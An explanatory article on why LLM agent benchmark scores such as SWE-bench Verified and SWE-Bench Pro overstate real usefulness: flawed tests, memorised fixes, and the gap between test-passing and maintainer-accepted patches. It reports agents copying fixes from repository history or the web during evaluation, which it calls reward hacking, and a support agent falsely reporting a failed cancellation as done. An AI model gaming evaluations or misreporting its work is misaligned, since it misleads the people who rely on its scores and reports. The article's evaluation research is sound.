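# Why public benchmark scores for LLM agents differ from performance on real tasks, and how teams build evals that match their users' work

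## What do a public benchmark and a product eval each measure?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a request over many steps, calling tools, reading the results, and changing files, databases or other systems. Examples include coding assistants that edit a repository and customer-support bots that can issue refunds. People measure how well agents work in two main ways. A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a shared scoring rule. Anyone can run it, and model developers quote their scores when they release a model. A product eval is a test that a team builds to check whether its own agent does what its users need. "Eval" alone can mean any structured test, public or private.

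Public benchmarks and product evals both usually produce a percentage, so people can easily mistake one for an estimate of the other. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides, concludes that the model can handle incoming bug reports, and reorganises a team around it. The director has used an average over the benchmark's tasks to predict how the model will do on the team's own.

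### The parts of an eval

When a customer asks an online shop's support agent to cancel an order, the model itself can only produce text. The software around it, called the agent harness (or scaffold), gives it instructions and memory, passes its tool calls to the shop's order system and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Any score on agent work is therefore a score for a model in a particular harness.

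To turn the cancellation into a test, the team writes a task, which is one test case with defined inputs and a success criterion. The inputs might be the customer's opening message and a copy of the order database in which she has two pending orders. The criterion might be that the order she named is cancelled and the other is untouched. Each attempt by the agent is a trial. Anthropic's engineers run several trials per task because model outputs vary from run to run. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time (0.75³). This matters much more to a shop, which needs every cancellation to be right, than to someone who can pick the best of three drafts.

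The grader decides whether a trial passed, and it can be code, a model or a person. A few lines of code can look up the status of an order. Judging whether the agent was polite takes a person or a second language model, and if the team uses a model, it also has to check that model's judgments.

The trace and the outcome are also easy to confuse. The trace, or transcript, is the full record of a trial or user session, including messages, tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards. For example, if the cancellation call returns an error but the agent tells the customer that her order is cancelled, the parcel still ships. A grader that checks only the last message would pass this trial, while one that checks the database would fail it. An agent can also cancel the right order without checking who is asking, in which case the outcome is correct and the problem is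 visible only in the trace.

A public benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), already tests almost this job. It simulates support desks, each with a database, tools for reading and writing it, a written policy, and a simulated user whose instructions the agent cannot see. The retail policy, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, requires the agent to identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code, even when the customer supplies a user ID. Before cancelling an order, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. When the conversation ends, code compares the final database with a known goal state and checks that the agent communicated any required information, such as a price. The retail test set has 115 tasks, according to *Counsel* (2026). A shop could learn something from a model's results, but the orders, policy and customers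 are those of an invented shop.

### How SWE-bench makes and grades a task

The best-known agent benchmarks are about code, and SWE-bench set the pattern for many of them. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took their tasks from GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. There a user files an issue, which is typically a bug report or a request for a feature. A contributor answers with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. The construction had three stages:

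1. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files, a sign that the contributor had written a test for the fix.
3. They ran those tests on the code before the fix and again after it. A candidate survived only if at least one test went from failing to passing, and if everything installed and ran without errors.

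That left 2,294 tasks, about one pull request in forty.

The tests in each surviving pull request become the grader, and the rest of the change becomes the gold patch, the human-written reference solution. The agent sees neither. It gets the issue text, which averages 195 words, and the repository as it stood before the fix, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. It has to produce its own patch from these.

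OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task. The issue reports that kernS, a function in the mathematics library SymPy, crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The hidden test calls the function on the same input and checks that it returns the right expression. An agent can fix the bug in any way that produces this result.

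Grading then uses two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the patch resolves the issue; every task has at least one, and 40% have two or more. The pass-to-pass tests, also known as regression tests, passed before the fix and must still pass after it. The median task has 51 of them. A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test in both groups passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test gets no credit. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved, computed without anyone reading the code. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, scored 1.96%.

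The task fixes the inputs and the tests, but the evaluator must still choose how to run the agent. In its write-up *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes giving the agent a short prompt, a command line, two editing tools and a cap on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. It also cuts off network access and deletes the part of the repository's history that contains the human fix. It runs 484 of the 500 Verified tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines.

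"SWE-bench" can refer to several task sets, and scores on one do not transfer to another. The original, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of those tasks for vague issue descriptions and unfair tests, and kept 500. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons as flawed tests and contamination (benchmark tasks or solutions in a model's training data).

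SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, 276 come from startups' private code, and 858 stay hidden for later checks (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Its tasks require larger changes than the original's, with gold patches averaging 107 lines against 33. Human writers also add a list of requirements to each issue and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. Most people who quote a Pro score mean the score on the 731 public tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) presented a repaired version in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that cut the public set to 642 tasks. The strongest system they ran, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code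 harness, resolved 99.4% of them.

Dan and colleagues also say that each task's grader must accept any patch that does what the instruction asks, however the agent wrote it, and reject all others. A benchmark could meet this demanding standard on all 642 tasks without containing one request that resembles what a particular product's users ask for.

### What a product eval tests

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, which answers questions from courses taken by more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, describes product evals as tests of the whole product: the model, prompts, document retrieval, tools and application code. Its example is also an agent that cancels orders. The team might check that the agent picked the correct order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives the team little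 information about either behavior, since that benchmark has no connection to the shop's systems.

Anthropic's engineers sketch an eval for a related case, a refund for a frustrated customer. One grader checks the outcome, which must be a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another checks the trace for three tool calls: an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation. The conversation can last at most ten turns. A language model also grades the trace against a rubric, or list of written criteria, for empathy, clarity and whether the agent based its answer on the policy it looked up. Another company would need to change almost all of this. The $100 limit, for example, is a business decision, and a furniture shop would presumably choose a different one.

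Some of the problems a team finds this way have nothing to do with the model, so a better model would not fix them. A support agent may tell a customer that an order has shipped but give no tracking link, because nobody built a tool to fetch one. The advice on hamel.dev is to record this as a failure anyway. A benchmark that supplies its own tools could not reveal that the product lacks one. For the same reason, Anthropic's engineers want the agent in the eval to work roughly as it does in production.

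Public benchmarks and product evals also serve different people. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that benchmarking practice has conflated the needs of model developers with those of people who build applications on those models, which makes it hard to tell which agent would suit a given application. A model developer wants to know whether a new model is better at a broad class of work, while the shop wants to know whether cancellations go through.

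Because a product eval closely fits one team's work, its result means little to anyone else. Ganhotra complains that outsiders can't check the internal benchmark scores that now appear in launch announcements, such as those from OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)" and Cursor's CursorBench. A product eval that stays inside the team doesn't have this problem, because it only has to inform the people who built it.

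### Where the two numbers can part

None of the works cited so far uses the following frame; it is a simple bookkeeping device for keeping the possible causes of a gap apart. Let each verdict be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Then:

A benchmark score is the average of a grader's verdicts on how a model running in a test harness handles the benchmark's tasks. Usefulness is the average verdict of users who try the model on their own tasks in the shipped product.

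The wording shows three differences. The fourth is that the model may have seen the benchmark's answers during training, which the first average doesn't show.

| | SWE-bench | The shop's support agent in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks and requests | Resolved issues from open-source projects | Whatever customers write that day |
| Grader | Hidden tests | The customer, within the shop's rules |
| Conditions of the run | The evaluator's prompt, tools and limits | The shop's prompts and tools, and its live order system |
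| Prior exposure to answers | Issues and fixes are public | This morning's order is new |

The mix of tasks alone can change an agent's score substantially. Suppose, with invented figures, that the support agent gets 95% of cancellations and 50% of address changes right. On a benchmark with 80 cancellations and 20 address changes, it scores 86%. If the shop's real traffic is 30% cancellations and 70% address changes, the same agent scores 63.5% with the same harness and grader. If customers also reject one in ten of the trials that the grader passes, and accept none that it fails, the success rate drops to about 57%.

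A benchmark can also fail an agent that the user would say succeeded. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen. The customer would call that a success, but the airline might not. The user's verdict alone is not enough, because a customer who talks an agent into a refund against the rules will also be delighted. For most products, the person judging success needs to know both what the user wanted and what the business allows.

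Errors in a benchmark can also cancel out. Tests that reject correct patches lower the score and memorised answers raise it, so a benchmark could match the true figure closely by luck and then diverge from it with the next model. Similar average scores on a benchmark and a product eval at one point in time are therefore weak evidence that the two measure the same thing.

A product eval is the team's estimate of the second average, based on a sample of tasks and a grader that stands in for the users. It can go wrong in the same places as a public benchmark, but the team can inspect and change every part of it.

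### What benchmarks are good for

The main strength of public benchmarks is comparison under shared rules. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs every model in the same plain command-line harness instead of each developer's own, so that differences between harnesses aren't mistaken for differences between models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* combines three benchmarks with 322 tasks in all, averages three attempts at each task, and reports cost and running time alongside the score. Few product teams could afford to test as many options themselves as these public comparisons cover.

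Public benchmarks are also cheap to use, because somebody else has paid for the tasks and code does most of the grading. A team that only reads the published results pays nothing. Checking the tasks can take a lot of work, though. For Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected defects in existing tasks.

A team can use those results to draw up a shortlist. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how practitioners use benchmarks, found that scores more often serve to rule a model out than to select one, and that a high score does not guarantee deployment. hamel.dev likewise describes benchmark scores as a way to find a promising model to start from. Even the ranking stops helping near the maximum score, where Dan and colleagues warn that small differences among the strongest systems on V2 are not differences in capability. Scores for the open-weight, smaller and cheaper systems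 are still well spread out, from 87.2% to 97.5% on the full set and from 52.9% to 88.2% on a subset of 51 hard tasks, and a team that pays for every request may well be choosing among those systems.

Dan and colleagues also suggest that if a team's product is a coding agent and it fails a task that all recent systems solve, the team has reason to look for a fault in the product.

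## Do SWE-bench scores measure coding ability?

SWE-bench scores partly measure coding ability. An agent can't score well without fixing real bugs in large codebases, and the rise from 1.96% in 2023 to over 90% in 2026 reflects a lot of progress in doing so. But the score also depends on how well the agent guesses details that appear only in the hidden tests, whether the model saw the human fix during training, and whether the agent could look up the fix during the run. Among the strongest models, these other factors can account for much of the difference between two scores. Most of the evidence comes from two OpenAI audits published in 2026, one of SWE-bench Verified and one of SWE-Bench Pro.

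### Tests that reject correct patches

One of the unfair tests that led OpenAI to create SWE-bench Verified required the exact wording of a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is being phased out). Contributors had agreed on that wording in a discussion the agent never sees, so OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible.

By February 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI had experienced engineers review the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. They found material flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow, enforcing implementation details that a correct patch need not share. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide, checking for functionality that the task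 description left out. The other flawed tasks (5.1%) had assorted problems.

The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too narrow. Pylint, a code checker for Python, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue, a user reports that the diagrams ignore type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds, and shows the output they want. The contributor who fixed this happened to put part of the work in a new function named `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. If the function doesn't exist, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, so a patch that draws correct diagrams using a differently named function fails.

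The tests for sympy-18199 are too broad. A SymPy user reported a bug in `nthroot_mod`, a function that looks for values of x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The function missed the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The pull request that fixed this bug also closed two other issues with the function and extended it to values of p that are not prime. The task description contains only the issue about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

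The people who filed these issues would probably have been happy with the patches that the tests reject.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard part of Verified. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model tended to fail, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails, so the other 362 tasks presumably have fewer unfair tests. o3 solved those 362 consistently, which shows that an agent can pass their tests, but the tests may still accept bad patches. The 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated for all of Verified. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

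### Remembering the fix

OpenAI's engineers noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the remark that Django had perhaps added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". A model can learn this from Django's release notes, so keeping SWE-bench itself out of the training data isn't enough to prevent this kind of contamination.

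This example also shows why memory helps most on underspecified tasks. A capable model can work out the fix when the issue specifies everything the tests check, so remembering it mostly saves effort. But if the tests need a name that appears nowhere in the issue or the code, even a highly skilled model has to remember it or guess. In an example with invented figures, two equally skilled models solve all 418 tasks outside the flawed 82, and one also solves 40 of the flawed tasks because it remembers the missing details. That model scores 91.6% and the other scores 83.6%, entirely because of memory.

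To see how common such memories were, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and it got 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in its questions. The post prints one example per company:

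- GPT-5.2 got a task ID and most of the issue's title, and produced the two-line check that fixes a Django login function. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch. The two lines do match, but the model's version puts them too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another field name.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it word for word. The gold patch deletes these lines, so an agent working on the task could read them in the repository anyway.
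- Gemini 3 Flash got only the task ID, and reproduced details of the issue and the corrected pattern for valid Django usernames, including the line numbers of the change.

OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training. But its post doesn't give a contamination rate for each model, so readers can't use the results to work out how many points to subtract from a score.

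*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this. It started with a recall test. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece to a model that had no access to the repository, and noted any details the model added that it hadn't yet seen. Every model recalled concrete parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18% of Verified tasks. Every model also showed some clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks, but that could be as little as naming the affected file. A model that knows a famous library well might sometimes guess the file, so the 18% figure is better evidence of recall.

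The researchers then disguised the repositories by rewording the issues, renaming the projects' own files, classes and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordering definitions within files, and rewriting code near the bugs without changing what it did. After changing the code, they reran the tests to confirm that the old functions still worked and the bugs were still there. Success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused the largest drop. The agents also took more steps, and they spent more than 80% of the extra steps navigating the code.

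Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise simply makes tasks harder by applying the same disguises to issues filed after the models' release. The agents again needed extra steps, but their success rate did not fall. This makes familiarity the likelier explanation for the drop on Verified. The result matters to a team with a private codebase because no model will already be familiar with that code. However, the experiment used GPT-5.1 and three small, cheap models, so the size of the drop may not carry over to the models at the top of the leaderboard.

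There is some evidence of memorisation in a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. The security company Endor Labs has its own benchmark of whether agents write safe code, and its *Claude Fable 5 Mythos grade hype* reports confirmed cheating by the model on 38 of 200 tasks. Almost all of it came from remembering the projects' own fixes. Endor Labs counts this as cheating but says no instruction in the prompt can prevent it.

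Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the view that public data makes such benchmarks invalid. Press (2026) argues that models haven't memorised the answers, because they score about 0% when a benchmark first comes out. Results from 2023 give him some support. The fixes were already public, but the best model solved fewer than 2% of tasks, so having the fix in its training data was clearly not enough. But later models have recited parts of the fixes, so the low early scores don't rule out that memorisation raises today's scores.

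### How can a model score above 84%?

If an agent could solve none of the 82 flawed tasks, its highest possible score on Verified would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was just below that, at 80.9%, which fits OpenAI's suspicion that flaws in the benchmark were limiting scores.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, the latter apparently the highest any developer has published. A score of 95.5% means about 22 failures. Even if all of these were among the 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had described as "extremely difficult or impossible", Mythos 5 must have passed about 60 of them.

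Memory could explain this, but so could other things. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs, so o3 may have solved some of them in a few runs. A stronger model may also be better at guessing what a project's maintainers would do. `get_annotation` is a fairly natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and an agent that reads the code around `nthroot_mod` might repair its other faults too. Finally, an agent may find the fix during the run if its environment allows it.

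Outsiders can't yet tell these explanations apart because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI didn't publish a list of the flawed tasks. With that list, anyone could compare a model's success on the 82 flawed tasks with its success on the rest, then read its traces to see where the missing details came from. Anthropic screens for memorisation, but its June report gives no adjusted score alongside the 95.5% and refers readers to an earlier model's report for details of the screening. Until somebody publishes a comparison of the flawed tasks with the rest, the points above 84% are poor evidence of better bug-fixing.

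### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. Over eight months the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI audited Pro as well.

The results, which OpenAI published in July 2026, were not much better than those for Verified. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. A closer review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), while experienced engineers found 249 (34.1%). These two counts lie behind the 30% estimate and the withdrawn recommendation. OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds, two of which are the narrow and wide tests of the February audit under new names:

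| Flaw | What is wrong | Usual effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overly strict tests ("narrow" in February) | The tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt ("wide" in February) | The prompt omits requirements that the tests check and that an agent can't reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass | Too high |
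| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong result or contradicts the tests | Too low |

Low-coverage tests make some broken tasks too easy rather than impossible to pass. Dan and colleagues, who later repaired the benchmark, describe a task that asks for a new cache, which keeps data ready for reuse. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so an agent could pass with a cache that never stores or returns anything.

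A ceiling for Pro therefore has to exclude the low-coverage tasks. The engineers chose low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agent review did so in 4.1% (about 30). That leaves 180 tasks by the engineers' count, and 170 by the agent review's, in which the flaw works against the agent being tested. The two reviews differ by 49 tasks when low coverage is included, but by only about ten when it is excluded. The ceiling is 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agent review's, and the best reported score, 80.3%, is again above both.

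*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which similarly estimates that between 15% and 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguities or tests that are too narrow. The auditor raised this with the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

Some agents also pass unfair tests. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. On the original versions, all the agents they ran had failed the same 18 tasks, but at least one agent had passed each of the other nine despite the faulty instructions. One of the 18 asks for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When the scanner can't read an application's name, the hidden test expects "Sample", but agents that followed the instruction reported "Sample.app". Once the instruction said to remove the extension, all five systems in the comparison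 solved the task, so they had lacked that detail rather than the ability to write the code.

### Looking up the fix

An agent that doesn't remember a fix may still be able to find it during the run. Programmers usually keep code in a repository that stores every earlier version. If an evaluator copies the repository after the maintainers fixed the bug and only resets the files to an earlier date, the fix may still be in the history. Both SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro were released with environments that had this fault. An agent with internet access can also find the fix in the merged pull request on GitHub.

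Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how much retrieving existing fixes raises scores for Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An AI auditor read all 731 traces of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful ones. When Cursor blocked access to the repository history and restricted the internet, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while that of the older Opus 4.6 changed by less than a point. Cursor has a stake in these results because it promotes a rival benchmark, though the largest drop it published was for its own model.

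The share of copied fixes overstates how much copying inflated the score. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, and if 63% of its successes involved copying, those successes make up about 55 points of the score. Only 14 points disappeared when copying became harder, so Opus 4.8 could probably have solved roughly three quarters of the copied tasks itself. Dan and colleagues found something similar with a frontier model that had copied the reference solution on 351 tasks. It still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

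Evaluators can largely prevent this by blocking access to the repository's history and the internet, as Epoch AI does, and SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed future history from their environments. These measures don't stop a model from recalling solutions it saw in training, so Dan and colleagues list memorisation as a remaining limitation of their repaired benchmark.

### The repaired benchmark and what developers report now

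The most substantial reply to the audits came from Pro's makers. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. Together these make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's 30%, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. In 228 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific changes were to the grading files or to facts about the environment. To check a rewritten instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a patch from the new text alone. The rewrite was accepted only if this patch passed the hidden tests.

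The repairs changed the gap between models as well as their scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 79.2% on the original Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6%, a gap of 14.6 points. On V2 they scored 99.4% and 95.5%, a gap of 3.9 points. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in their settings as well as their tasks, and either model may have memorised some of the fixes. But a buyer who took the original gap to mean that one model was far better at fixing bugs would have been relying largely on tasks with faulty instructions or grading.

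Developers know about these problems and still publish the scores. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk beside the model's Pro score and mentioned evidence of memorisation. He also notes that Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its memorisation screens had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. By September, Anthropic no longer listed Verified in its main results, but it still reported 81.2% on the original Pro for Claude Fable 5.1, about two months after OpenAI had stopped recommending that benchmark.

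Artificial Analysis went further and dropped Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks from the company Datacurve. As *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains, people wrote DeepSWE's problems and tests specifically for the benchmark, so models have no earlier human fix to remember or look up.

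Newly written tasks can have the same faults as older ones. Anthropic reports that DeepSWE's hidden tests often fit only one reference solution, and that Fable 5.1 failed some of them with work that was equally valid or more thorough, for example because it had added input checks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in explaining away its model's failures, but OpenAI found the same fault in pylint-4551. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces another 100 tasks by practising engineers, reports that the strongest agents are already clustered at the top of earlier leaderboards that use specially written tasks.

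Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail with the results of manual review, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would be especially useful to a team choosing a model. If one model leads another by ten points on the full benchmark but by only one point on the cleaner subset, the lead probably won't carry over to the team's own code.

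## Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

Hidden tests sometimes fail patches that maintainers would merge, and they also pass some that maintainers would turn down. Because maintainers have to maintain the code they merge, they check not only that a patch works but also that it follows the project's conventions and that other people will be able to read it. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

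### METR's maintainer study

METR's Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in Verified. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

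The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They gave their main reason for each rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR mixed in 47 of the human-written gold patches and didn't tell the maintainers who had written which patch. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might recognise an old fix or code typical of an AI model.

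METR used the gold patches as a baseline. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had already merged every one. The maintainers rated the average gold patch as about 90% of the way to mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR treated the disagreement as noise in human review and divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, counting patches that failed the tests as rejected. For example, if the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

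After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted its code on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but there is a gap across this whole range. The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it's unclear whether pytest has higher standards or had a stricter reviewer.

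### Why the maintainers rejected patches

Some rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't properly fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed a real error. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites separate evidence of missed errors from an earlier project, SWE-ABS, which wrote stronger tests for Verified. These rejected about 20% of the previously accepted patches from 30 leading submissions.

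The reasons for rejection differed between models in ways that test scores don't show. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of test-passing patches in METR's sample, 61 and 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Acceptance barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would have failed the tests with the earlier model failed only on code quality with the later one.

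METR also found what it calls weak evidence that the gap was growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best available at release. The trend for scikit-learn was the opposite. Five models are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

The study also converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. This gap looks larger than the difference in acceptance because success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate shortens the time horizon a lot. The estimates also rely on rough time ranges,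 such as 15 minutes to an hour, and Verified has few very short or very long tasks. METR is confident that the tests overstate the time horizon by a large factor but draws no conclusion about how fast the gap is growing.

### One attempt and no feedback

The agents in METR's study got one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Many of the rejected patches might have needed only another round of revision, which is common in real projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that maintainers merged most pull requests written with Claude Code, but nearly half of those only after a human had revised them.

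METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It tested only one harness, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request, though METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made their standard more lenient than usual. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the figure of one half may not hold for the models of late 2026.

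### How often do the tests reject good work?

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, which assumes that the tests never fail a patch maintainers would accept. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one task (3.7%). This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 Verified tasks.

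Much of the difference comes from which tasks each organisation looked at. OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR used patches left over from a pilot and a later check, without selecting for repeated failure. Aggarwal and Hu show how much this selection matters. They had two language models read the issue and tests of every Verified task, and flagged a task if both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. They flagged 23% of all tasks, 5% of those that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions solved, and 85% of those that none of the 30 solved.

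OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR looked for patches that the tests had rejected but a maintainer wanted. An unfair test doesn't add to METR's count if the agent's patch is wrong, or if the patch is correct but too badly written for a maintainer to accept. Verified can therefore contain many unfair tests even though METR counted only one patch.

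One case in 27 is also a rough estimate. The true rate could be nearly one in five, which would make METR's adjusted gap about 12 points instead of 24.

Unfair tests probably matter more for today's models, which fail fewer tasks for other reasons. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions. All of these patches had failed the original tests, and 61% passed the new ones. Some may have passed only because the new tests were too lenient. When the researchers required the model to loosen tests on unflagged tasks, 29% of failed patches passed. Still, the higher rate on flagged tasks suggests that many of the original rejections were unfair.

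### Benchmarks with maintainers' rules

Some newer benchmarks build the maintainers' standards into the grader. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote down what would make them refuse a patch, such as a bug, poor performance or changes to unrelated files. A patch that fails any of these criteria, called blockers, scores zero. Other criteria, such as readability, only raise or lower the score. One check runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there would not have caught the bug.

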